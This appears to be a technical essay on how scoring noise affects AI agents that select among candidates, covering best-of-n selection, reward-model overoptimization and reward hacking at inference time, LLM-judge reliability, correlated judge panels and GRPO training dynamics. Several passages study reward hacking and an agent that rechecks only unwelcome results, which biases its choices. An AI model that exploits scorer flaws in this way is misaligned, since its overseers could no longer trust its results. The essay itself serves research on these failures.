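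Gui and colleagues give the same rule for individual scores. The odds that a candidate with a given score is correct are the original odds multiplied by how common that score is among correct candidates and divided by how common it is among incorrect ones. Their three limits for normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors correspond to curves whose starting slopes are infinite, finite but above one, and exactly one. Researchers can therefore study the error tails by measuring the start of the curve, if they have enough candidates with known answers.

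### Reward models that stand in for the truth

True value is harder to establish for open-ended answers than for programs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true value, and trained smaller reward models to imitate them. They then used a small model's score to select answers from up to 60,000 candidates, and scored the selected answers with the large model. As the number of candidates grew, the small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose too, but in many cases it later fell.

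For best-of-n, they found that a simple formula fitted the curves:

> gain in true score = d·(α − β·d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Independent normal errors would produce only the first term, because the real gain would then be proportional to κₙ, which grows roughly as √(2 ln n), and d grows at the same rate apart from a constant factor. The second term therefore measures how far the real errors depart from the simple model. Because d grows so slowly with the number of candidates, small changes in α and β greatly change how many candidates it takes to reach the peak. A peak at d = 2 corresponds to about 150 candidates, and a peak at d = 3 to about 22,000.

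Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true value and the logarithm of their density is concave (as it is for normal, Laplace and uniform errors), adding candidates never lowers the expected true value of the one selected, whatever the distribution of true values. So where Gao and co-authors saw a decline, the small reward models must have had errors with heavier tails, or errors that depended on the true value of the answer. We can't tell which from the shape of the curve alone.

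In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define the *hacking threshold* as the number of candidates after which true reward falls. They state a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as the number of candidates grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If that is right, an agent that can measure true reward can stop adding candidates at the first decline after a rise.

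They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the best answers get either middling or extremely high scores, and the answers that score in between are bad. True reward can then rise, fall and rise again as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker claim that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than the curve relating score to average true value. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe only for scorers whose errors follow a simple pattern.

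To test how small a scoring flaw can matter, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 answers to one prompt and built an artificial scorer that was exact for most of them but reversed the order of the highest-scoring ones. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, choosing with a well-tuned softmax rule instead of always taking the top-scored answer improved the expected true reward by about 10% once there were roughly 50 or more candidates. The benefit appears at that point because the winner of 50 candidates comes from the top 5% in 92% of cases, compared with 40% for the winner of 10. Such a flaw would hardly change the result of an ordinary accuracy test, which averages over all answers.

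They also repeated the design of Gao and co-authors with very small reward models of 44 million parameters, some of them trained on data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. With 800 prompts and 12,600 answers to each, some of these reward models had a hacking threshold. With others, any selection lowered the true quality of the answers, so the best policy was not to select at all. These results show that the problem exists, but the reward models were too small and too badly trained to show how often it affects the ones people use.

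### How often real reward models fail

Gui and colleagues come closer to answering that, because their public data covers 13 reward models that developers had released for general use. The next table shows the effect of selection in the six combinations of reward model and task, all in programming, where the top-scoring answers were worse than average. A best number of 1 means any selection was harmful.

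| Reward model | Ranks the correct program first | Best number of candidates | Accuracy lost by 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B shows the classic pattern of a statistically clear rise followed by a fall, and its rise lasted for a single extra candidate. The others show a cruder failure. All six rank pairs of programs about as well as chance or worse, so they misrank programs across the whole range of scores, not only at the extreme. A developer would catch this with an ordinary accuracy test on programs.

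The wrong programs that scored highest looked polished: they were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more of them included documentation and ran without syntax errors. The failure also depended on which model wrote the programs. When Eurus-7B scored programs by Llama 3 8B, the top-scoring eighth were correct 13 percentage points more often than average. When it scored programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top-scoring eighth were correct 13 percentage points less often than average. A reward model that works with one agent may therefore fail with another.

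Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school problems (GSM8K), and four reward models scored them all. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, choosing from more candidates did not lower accuracy by a statistically significant amount for any of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set. The only clear decline came when a reward model called Tulu saw the answers to the competition problems without the questions. Accuracy then peaked at 4 candidates and dropped 6 points by 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual format removed most of the drop, so the unfamiliar format probably contributed more than the missing information.

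We can infer only a little from these results about the tails of real errors. In seven of the eight normal cases, accuracy peaked between 12 and 160 candidates, then fell by less than a point. In the simulations by Gui and colleagues, errors as heavy-tailed as Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom produced a clear decline within 512 candidates, so tails that heavy seem unlikely on these tasks. Exponential tails would produce a roughly flat curve, but so would normal errors if the remaining problems were ones that the language model almost never solves, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The results also can't rule out errors too rare to appear in a pool of 256.

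If real tails are close to exponential, the database agent's chance of choosing a plan with the extra budget stays near 54%, however many plans it drafts. The experiments did not test this case directly. They tested whether selection finds correct answers among incorrect ones. Those answers differ greatly in value, and a scorer that can tell them apart can still be useless for separating a value of 71 from a value of 70.

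### Models that score their own candidates

A language model that scores its own drafts applies the same knowledge and misconceptions to writing and scoring. Suppose it wrongly treats skipping a backup as an improvement to a migration plan, when it makes no difference. It includes this shortcut in 80% of its drafts and overrates those drafts by 5 points. With 100 drafts and random scoring errors of 10 points, it chooses a draft with the shortcut about 94% of the time. A scorer without the misconception would have left the figure at 80%. Selection makes the shared mistake worse, and the model's confidence in its choice doesn't reveal the problem.

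In 2024, Audrey Huang and co-authors offered an explanation in *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* for why scoring its own answers can help a language model, even though this adds no knowledge. A model can easily compute the probability it assigns to a given answer, but it can't easily find the answer with the highest probability, because there are too many possible answers to check. It can search for that answer by drawing many answers and keeping the most probable one. They call this *sharpening*, because it concentrates the model's output on answers that already had high probability.

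Sharpening can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the model's most probable answer is correct. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If it draws five answers and keeps the one it finds most probable, it is right whenever the right answer appears at least once, which happens 92% of the time. Now suppose the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. The best of five is then right at most 8% of the time, because it can be right only if that wrong answer never appears.

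The number of draws needed depends on how often the model produces its favorite answer. If it does so once in a thousand draws, selection needs on the order of a thousand candidates. Huang and co-authors call this *coverage* and prove that it limits any method that learns only from the model's own samples and their probabilities, unless the method also explores beyond the original model's samples.

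Sharpening selects answers by the model's own probability for them. That probability contains no fresh noise, so even a tiny difference settles the choice once both answers are in the pool. But the more probable answer isn't necessarily the more valuable one. If the extra computing budget is worth a point but the model gives slightly higher probability to plans without it, sharpening will favor those plans every time.

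Recent models can reason about their own proposals before ranking them, not just compare probabilities. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested whether this improves the choice of experiments. Six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small experiments, forecast which would succeed and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three other models judged the results.

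The proposers' first choices matched the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would have, but they did not measurably beat simply running whichever experiment the model had written down first. Plausibly, the order of writing already reflected the model's opinion, so ranking the list afterwards mostly repeated it. The proposers' forecasts beat one based only on the overall success rate, but a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the registered plans, did about as well. With seven papers, Kanke could have missed a modest benefit, and the judges were themselves models.

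Self-scoring works better when the scorer sees evidence that did not exist when it made the proposal. In the case that Sun and colleagues cite, deepseek-v4-flash picked among its own attempts at command-line tasks after reading records of what happened when it ran the commands. An error message in such a record can correct a belief that led to the attempt. A proposal for an experiment has no such record, because the experiment has not been run yet.

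### Judging research proposals

Plans whose results are months away are the hardest to score, and a general advantage, such as more computing power, might matter most for them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on one kind of such plan, proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Models have to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

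The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would agree with it 77% of the time, based on the scores of others who had rated the same proposals. The remaining models agreed about 41% of the time or more, and chance could explain all of their results.

Chance could explain much of the best result too. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the highest score would have averaged about 60%, because the highest of 19 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.84 standard deviations above the mean. This is the same winner's curse, applied to models instead of plans. The 60% estimate is a little too high, since models that judge the same pairs tend to make similar mistakes, which lowers the expected maximum. Fable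 5 also improved from 48% to 60% as it reasoned longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, but both tests used the same 92 pairs, so they aren't independent confirmation.

A larger benchmark would help. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals rebuilt from papers submitted to a major conference and labeled with the reviewers' soundness scores. With that many yes-or-no judgments, a model that guessed at random would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. But whether a proposal is sound is a narrower question than which project is worth doing.

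The labels in *TASTE* are also noisy. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident judgments were counted, and the two-point gap raised it further. Recordings of the discussions show some of the reasons researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 23% the two expected different experimental results.

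Noisy labels make a judge look less accurate than it is. If the labels and the other researchers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each must be right about 87% of the time for them to agree 77% of the time. A model that agrees with such labels in 60% of cases would then be right in about 64%. Label noise therefore doesn't explain the gap between the best model and the researchers, which would be about 23 points without the noise instead of 17.

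Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

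The way the proposals were produced may have made the test harder for models than for people. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals per question, then filtered them in several rounds of best-of-n selection until three per question remained. This removed most of the proposals with faults that Opus 4.6 could detect, so those left differed mainly in ways that it, and perhaps similar models, can't detect. If so, the 60% figure underestimates how well models would judge unfiltered proposals, but it describes well what happens at the end of a long selection by a model's own score, when few differences that the model can detect remain.

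A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote short answers and could not search the web. The objection is fair, and it also applies to many real uses of judge models, where a system scores hundreds of candidates and can give little time or computation to each.

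The scorer chose correctly 60% of the time on pairs of proposals that a confident expert had placed two points apart on a five-point scale. By the formula for two plans, that corresponds to an advantage of 0.36σ. If two proposals differed by a tenth as much, the same scorer would pick the better one about 51% of the time.

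## Can scoring the same action again remove the noise?

Averaging repeated scores reduces fresh noise, but the number of scores needed grows with the square of σ/Δ. If all of the database agent's 10-point error were fresh, it would need about 540 scores of each plan to have a 95% chance of choosing the one that is better by a point. Averaging doesn't remove persistent error, and judge models seem to have a lot of it. Adding other judge models removes some of it, but less than it would if the models didn't share many mistakes.

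### What averaging costs

Suppose the agent scores each plan k times and compares the averages. If every error is fresh and independent of the others, the average of k errors has variance σ²/k and standard deviation σ/√k. The chance of choosing the better plan becomes

> P(A) = Φ(Δ·√k / (√2·σ)).

This reaches 95% when the quantity in parentheses is 1.645, so

> k = 2 × 1.645² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 5.4 × (σ/Δ)².

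| Advantage relative to error (Δ/σ) | Scores of each plan for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 541 |
| 0.01 | about 54,000 |

The database agent is in the fourth row and needs 1,082 scores in total. If its two plans share nearly all their steps, so that each has only half a point of error that the other doesn't share, the agent moves to the first row and needs only four scores, two for each plan.

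With the same 1,082 scores, the agent could instead draft 1,082 plans, half of each kind, and score each one once. The better kind would then win only about 58% of the time. Averaging k scores divides the effective temperature by √k, whereas drawing more candidates lowers it only as fast as κₙ grows, which is very slowly. Repeated scoring is therefore a much better way to make a small difference decisive, provided each score has fresh noise.

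The best way to find a good plan is to divide the scoring budget between trying more candidates and scoring each one repeatedly. For example, suppose the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of τ = 1, the error in each score has a standard deviation of σ = 2 and is independent each time, and the budget is 100 scores. Scoring 100 candidates once each gains 1.1 over a random pick, scoring 20 candidates five times each gains 1.4, and scoring 10 candidates ten times each gains 1.3. But averaging can at best match a perfect scorer, so real differences among plans of the same kind still limit how much one kind's small average advantage affects the choice.

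If the agent scores both plans repeatedly and counts only which one wins each round until one has a clear majority, it loses information, because a win by 30 points counts no more than a win by one. It needs about 850 rounds this way, π/2 times the 541 it needs when it averages the scores.

Developers can remove some fresh noise with almost no extra computation. A judge model that grades without reasoning first computes a probability for every possible grade, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A developer who can read the probabilities can calculate the average grade that unlimited repetitions would give. This does not work for a judge that reasons before it grades, because the grade depends on which of countless possible lines of reasoning it happens to write.

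### The fewest scores that could be enough

A cleverer procedure can save some scores, but it can't escape the square of σ/Δ. Statisticians and computer scientists study this problem as *best-arm identification*, where an arm is an option that returns a noisy value each time someone tries it, like the lever of a slot machine. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, consider procedures that may stop whenever they like, but must pick the wrong option with probability at most δ, however small the gap between the options. For two options with normal errors of equal size, they prove that the average total number of scores is at least

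> (8σ²/Δ²) · ln(1/(2.4δ)).

They also show that a stopping rule from 1970 comes as close to this bound as one likes when δ is small enough.

For the database agent, with δ = 5%, the bound is about 1,700 scores. The figure of 1,082 above is lower because it is for an agent that knows the advantage is one point. If the advantage were really half a point, that agent would stop too soon and choose wrongly 21% of the time. A procedure that works for an advantage of any size must keep scoring until it can rule out that kind of mistake.

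If the agent does know the size of the gap and only needs to find out which plan is ahead, it can use fewer scores on average by not fixing the number in advance. A test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945 adds up the scores as they come in, and here it would stop as soon as one plan's total was 294 points ahead. It takes about 265 scores of each plan on average, half as many as the fixed test, but the number still grows as (σ/Δ)².

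When one plan's scores are noisier than the other's, the agent should score each plan in proportion to its error. With errors of 10 and 20 points, the agent should give two thirds of the scores to the second plan. It then needs 10% fewer scores than with an even split to estimate the difference between the plans equally precisely.

When there are many options, each one adds to the number of scores needed to find the best. Chen and Li's *Open Problem* (2016) cites a 2004 proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that this number is at least proportional to the sum of 1/Δ² over all the options except the best, where Δ is how far each one falls short of the best. A near-tie therefore adds far more to the bound than an option that is clearly worse. Ten plans that are one point worse than the best add as much as 4,000 plans that are 20 points worse. Chen and Li also conjectured a more exact formula for the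 number of scores, which *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture* (2026) confirms.

An agent may reasonably decide that a near-tie isn't worth resolving. The 1,082 scores raise its chance of choosing the better plan from 53% to 95%, and the better plan is worth one point more, so the expected gain is 0.42 points. If the computing time or delay from each score outweighs a gain of about 0.0004 points, the full test isn't worth running, and the agent should stop well before the end. A single decision will rarely justify that much scoring, although training can spread the scoring over many episodes.

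### How steady judge models are

Yagubyan repeated the comparison of each of 29 pairs 50 times, which gives an idea of how much fresh noise there is. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its majority verdict for that pair. Each judge was almost perfectly consistent on many pairs, but on 8 of the 29, more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority.

Yagubyan then estimated how many votes it takes to reproduce the verdict of all 50. A single vote matched it 87% of the time, the majority of 3 votes about 90%, and the majority of 11 votes 95%. But on the harder half of the pairs, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and 50 were too few to reach 95%. Harder pairs need so many more votes because the number required grows with the square of σ/Δ. If a judge prefers one answer 55% of the time, it takes about 270 votes for the majority to favor that answer with 95% probability.

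When the judges graded each answer separately on a 10-point scale, a single grade had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points from one run to the next. The average difference between two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. By the formula above, putting two answers in the right order 95% of the time takes about 54 grades of each answer if they differ by 0.19 points, and about 15 if they differ by 0.36.

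The "right order" here is the judge's own long-run opinion. Yagubyan had no correct verdicts to compare it with, so the 11 votes measure only how quickly that opinion becomes stable. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 pairs. In another test, rewording a judge's instruction changed its majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Where two majority verdicts conflict, at least one must be wrong, and more votes under the same conditions won't correct it.

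Setting the sampling temperature to zero also makes a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. It reduced the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's share remained high even at temperature zero, so some of the variation seems to come from how the provider runs the model.

### What a reliability figure measures

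Yagubyan also reports that single grades had a reliability of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Researchers disagree about what one can infer about a judge from such figures.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) give a judge model several versions of its instruction that differ only in typos, line breaks or synonyms. They then fit a statistical model in which each answer has a hidden quality that all versions measure. They define reliability as the share of the variance in these qualities that isn't due to uncertainty in the estimates, and take a value below 0.7 as a sign that the judge model itself lacks the basic ability to act as a judge.

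*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects that such a figure depends on the answers as well as the judge. In its main study, a judge checked ten elements in each of 180 answers, and its verdicts had a standard reliability coefficient of 0.522. With every error in the verdicts corrected, the coefficient was 0.523. In a simulation that kept the error rate at the judge's measured 4.72% and changed only the spread of quality among the answers, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

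The objection follows from the definition of reliability, τ²/(τ² + σ²). A scorer with a 10-point error has a reliability of 50% on plans whose true values have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 1% if that standard deviation is one point. A low figure therefore shows that the model's scores are a poor guide to *these* candidates, which is what an agent choosing among them needs to know, but not that the model is a bad judge in general. Yagubyan's answers were nearly all good, with average grades above 9 out of 10, so the same judges would probably have had a higher reliability on a more mixed set.

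These figures may also be too high. Yagubyan counts only the variation between runs as error, so a judge that always overrates the same answer by two points looks perfectly reliable. Choi and colleagues also vary the wording, which exposes some persistent error, but their measure still treats a mistake that the judge makes under every wording as part of the answer's quality. They check for such mistakes separately by comparing the judge with people.

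### Error that comes back every time

Let σ_f be the standard deviation of the fresh part of the error and σ_p that of the persistent part. After k scores of the same action, the variance of the average error is

> σ_p² + σ_f²/k.

Only the second term shrinks. The next table shows what this means for the database agent, whose total error is 10 points. (Persistent error that both plans share cancels, as before, so the table counts only error that differs between them.)

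| Share of error variance that is persistent | 1 score of each plan | 100 scores | Unlimited scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 76% | 100% |
| 1% | 53% | 69% | 76% |
| 10% | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| 50% | 53% | 54% | 54% |

If even 1% of the error variance persists when the same action is scored again, no amount of rescoring will let the agent choose an action with a 1-point advantage 95% of the time. To reach 95%, persistent error would have to make up less than 0.2% of the error variance, which means a standard deviation below 0.43 points.

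Real judges are far from that. In Sunkavalli's essay study, each judge graded every essay three times, which lets us separate the sources of variation.

| Source of variation in the grades | Share of variance | Effect of averaging one judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays, and between the topics set | 60.2% | None |
| Overall severity of the judge | 16.7% | None, but it cancels when one judge compares two essays |
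| How a particular judge reads a particular essay or topic | 15.3% | None |
| Change from one grading to the next | 7.8% | Shrinks toward zero |

When a judge compares two essays on the same topic, the error that doesn't cancel has a standard deviation of about 73 points on the 1,000-point scale with a single grading, and about 59 points with unlimited gradings. Repetition removes only a fifth of the error. To win 95% of the time, an essay would have to be better by 170 points with one grading and by 137 with unlimited gradings. These figures are too low, because a mistake that all 12 judges make about an essay is counted in the first row of the table as a real difference in quality.

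Nine of the judges met the usual standard of repeatability (a coefficient of at least 0.80) with one grading, and the other three needed two. Sunkavalli also tested accuracy by having the judges grade four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored. On three of the four sets, the best judge's typical error was at least as large as the typical difference between the two people.

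An evaluator can turn some persistent error into fresh noise by changing the conditions between repetitions. If the judge sees the two plans in a different order each time, a preference for whichever comes first averages out. Rewording the instruction each time does the same for errors due to wording. But a misconception about databases would affect the judge's scores whatever the wording or order, so only a scorer without that misconception could correct it.

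### How many judges a panel is worth

Different models might have different misconceptions, which is the argument for a panel. Suppose k judges score an action, each with an error of variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

> σ²·(1 + (k−1)ρ)/k.

Independent judges numbering m would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of judges*,

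> m = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ).

As the number of judges k grows, the equivalent number of independent judges m approaches 1/ρ without exceeding it. With ρ = 0.5, averaging a thousand judges reduces noise less than averaging two independent ones. The same formula applies when one judge scores repeatedly, with ρ as the share of its error variance that persists across scorings. In Sunkavalli's study, that share is about 0.65 for two essays on the same topic, so averaging unlimited gradings by one judge reduces noise only as much as about 1.5 independent gradings would.

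Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven families were. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already worth 1.96, and no number of judges with that average correlation would be worth more than about 2.6.

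The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have led to fewer than one such case. Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9% of the time.

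The models' shared errors can't be due only to ambiguous questions. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, and the models may share a defensible reading that most people rejected. But the effective number was only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 1.99 on a different test, in which the same models chose the better of two answers to a prompt.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found somewhat more independence among weaker judges. They made ten judges from five small open-weight models, each given two styles of instruction, and had them choose between two answers on 1,133 prompts. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. On a subset of 400 prompts, they also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 92% of the time on average. Although these three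 models come from different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.41 independent judges.

If the errors in the database agent's scores were correlated to the same degree, a panel of unlimited size would reduce its 10-point error to between 4.5 and 7.5 points. The agent would then choose the better plan 54% to 56% of the time. These estimates are rough because both studies measured whether verdicts on varied questions were right or wrong, rather than errors in the scores of two similar plans.

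The panel with the highest effective number is not always the best, because accurate judges that share mistakes can beat a more independent panel with weaker members. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with the five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.83, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

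The effective number can rise while a panel gets worse. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answer on some prompts where judges with a strong position bias had already supported the other answer. As the share of such prompts grew to 20%, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number estimated from it rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But at 20%, verdicts supported by at least three quarters of the judges were correct only 79% of the time. Measuring a panel's average correlation therefore can't replace checking its verdicts against known answers.

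### Whether longer reasoning counts as scoring again

A model that reasons for longer may weigh the same options several times before it decides. The errors in these evaluations aren't independent, because later steps build on earlier ones and an early mistake can affect everything after it. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't reduce noise the way averaging independent scores would.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error on a question into *bias*, the error of its average answer, and *variance*, the scatter of its answers around that average. These correspond to persistent error and fresh noise. They averaged up to 32 separate answers from o4-mini on difficult science questions. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same, as the formula predicts.

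Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy, but the share of the error due to variance fell only slightly, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it didn't fall at all. If longer reasoning worked mainly by averaging, that share should have fallen sharply.

They also compared longer and shorter lines of reasoning on the same question, with the same budget. The longer ones were about as accurate, but variance made up a larger share of their errors, possibly because models write more when their reasoning has gone wrong. Whatever the reason, averaging several separate runs should help most on questions where each run is long, because more of the error there is variance, which averaging reduces. However, they tested older models on multiple-choice and programming tasks, and judging plans may be different.

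*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which reasoning, unlike averaging, could add noise. Each useful step corrects part of the bias but adds some noise, so the total error first falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer. If the steps break the problem down badly, bias grows instead. Under this model, an agent would do best to reason for a moderate time to reduce the bias, then start again from scratch several times and average the results to reduce the noise.

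The evidence that reasoning reduces bias in judging tasks is mixed. In *TASTE*, the best model agreed with experts more often as it reasoned longer, though on only 92 pairs. In Kohli's study, asking the nine judges to reason step by step lowered the accuracy of their majority vote from 72.0% to 69.2%. It also raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46, which reduced the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.94. Reasoning seems to have led different models in that study to the same wrong conclusions.

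Longer reasoning can also introduce bias if a model reconsiders only the results it doesn't like. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which models estimated quantities, and estimates on one side of a threshold were unwelcome given the model's own values. Most models reasoned longer, and made more separate estimates, when their first estimate was on the unwelcome side. With Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on 8 of 9 questions, but the paper warns against concluding from this that the extra reasoning reduced the bias.

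Such selective checking can have a large effect. Suppose two plans are equally good, all errors are fresh, and the agent slightly prefers one of them. It scores both plans once and stops if its favorite is ahead. Otherwise, it scores both again and chooses the plan with the higher average. Every score is unbiased, but the favorite wins 62.5% of the time. With 10-point errors, the optional second scoring has the same effect as a true advantage of 4.5 points. Even if the favorite were worse by a point, it would still win 59% of the time. Wald's test also uses the scores to determine whether to continue, but it applies the same rule to both plans, so it favors neither.

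## Does training average the noise away?

Reinforcement learning averages away noise that varies independently between episodes, because it combines scores from many thousands of them. A difference in average score that barely affects a single choice can therefore have a growing effect over training, until the model almost always chooses the higher-scoring action. Training also amplifies errors that consistently favor the same kind of action, since these don't cancel. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, or a short training run, can keep a small difference from becoming decisive.

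### How small differences add up

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a score for each (the *reward*) and changes slightly, so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Its *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it picks its actions. Suppose the database agent drafts one plan of each kind in every round, scores both, and adds η times the difference in score to its log-odds of choosing the kind with the extra budget. The number η is the learning rate. After T rounds, the log-odds have changed by

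> η · (T·Δ + the sum of T differences in error).

The advantage's total contribution grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds. If the errors are fresh each round, their sum has a standard deviation of √(2T)·σ, which grows only as √T. With a 1-point advantage and 10-point errors, the advantage contributes 100 points after 100 rounds, while the noise is typically about 141 points in either direction. After 10,000 rounds, the advantage contributes 10,000 points and the noise about 1,400. With η = 0.001, the odds in favor of the extra budget are then around 22,000 to 1, compared with 1.12 to 1 for a single choice between two scored plans.

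The scores are no more informative than when the agent rescored two fixed plans, so it still takes 541 rounds for the total to favor the better kind of plan with 95% probability. But the model keeps what it has learned and applies it to every later decision. If each round is a different task, even persistent errors specific to one plan tend to cancel, as long as they average zero for each kind of plan. A model that sees the same tasks repeatedly may instead learn the errors specific to each task. Unlike a loop that keeps any change that scores better, this update can move the policy in either direction, so later rounds tend to undo the effect of a lucky score.

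Differences in pass rates compound in a similar way. Suppose plans with the extra budget pass a test 71% of the time and other plans pass 70% of the time. If the agent learns to draft the two kinds of plan in the same proportions as among the plans that passed, each round of training multiplies the odds that a draft includes the extra budget by 71/70. Starting from a 1% share, plans with the extra budget make up half of all drafts after 324 rounds and 95% after 532.

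### The index J and the direction of learning

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model this process for tasks where each answer passes or fails a check. They study a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Subtracting the average removes any reward error that all the answers share.

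As before, t and f are the shares of correct and incorrect answers that pass. The false-negative rate is 1 − t. The model assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A correct answer then earns an average reward of t and an incorrect one f, so the gap between them is

> J = t − f.

This quantity is *Youden's index*, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin flip has J = 0. If J is negative, incorrect answers pass more often than correct ones.

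Now write x for the share of the model's answers that are correct, and s for the standard deviation of the rewards. After GRPO divides by s, correct and incorrect answers differ by J/s on average. The resulting change in the log-odds of a correct answer is proportional to x(1 − x)·J/s, because the model can learn from the contrast only if it produces both kinds of answer. A change in log-odds then changes the share itself by x(1 − x) times as much. Together these steps give

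> dx/dt = η · (J/s) · x²(1 − x)².

For any x between 0 and 1, J is the only factor that can be zero or negative. If J is positive, the share of correct answers rises toward 100%. If J is negative, the share falls toward zero, and if J is zero, the share has no tendency to rise or fall. In this model, noise that leaves J positive slows learning without changing where it ends. A test that passes 95% of correct programs and 5% of incorrect ones has J = 0.9, so training on it would lead toward 100% correct programs. The same test left an agent that only selected among its drafts at 16% correct.

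When there are many ways of answering, they compete. In the simplest version, the share pᵢ of each way follows the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

> dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ · (Fᵢ − F̄).

Here Fᵢ is the average normalized reward of that way of answering, and F̄ is the average over all ways of answering. A way of answering spreads as long as it scores above the average, however small its advantage. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence for this by comparing QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, with the model it started from. On four sets of math problems, QwQ-32B mostly used the reasoning patterns that had been most accurate in the earlier model.

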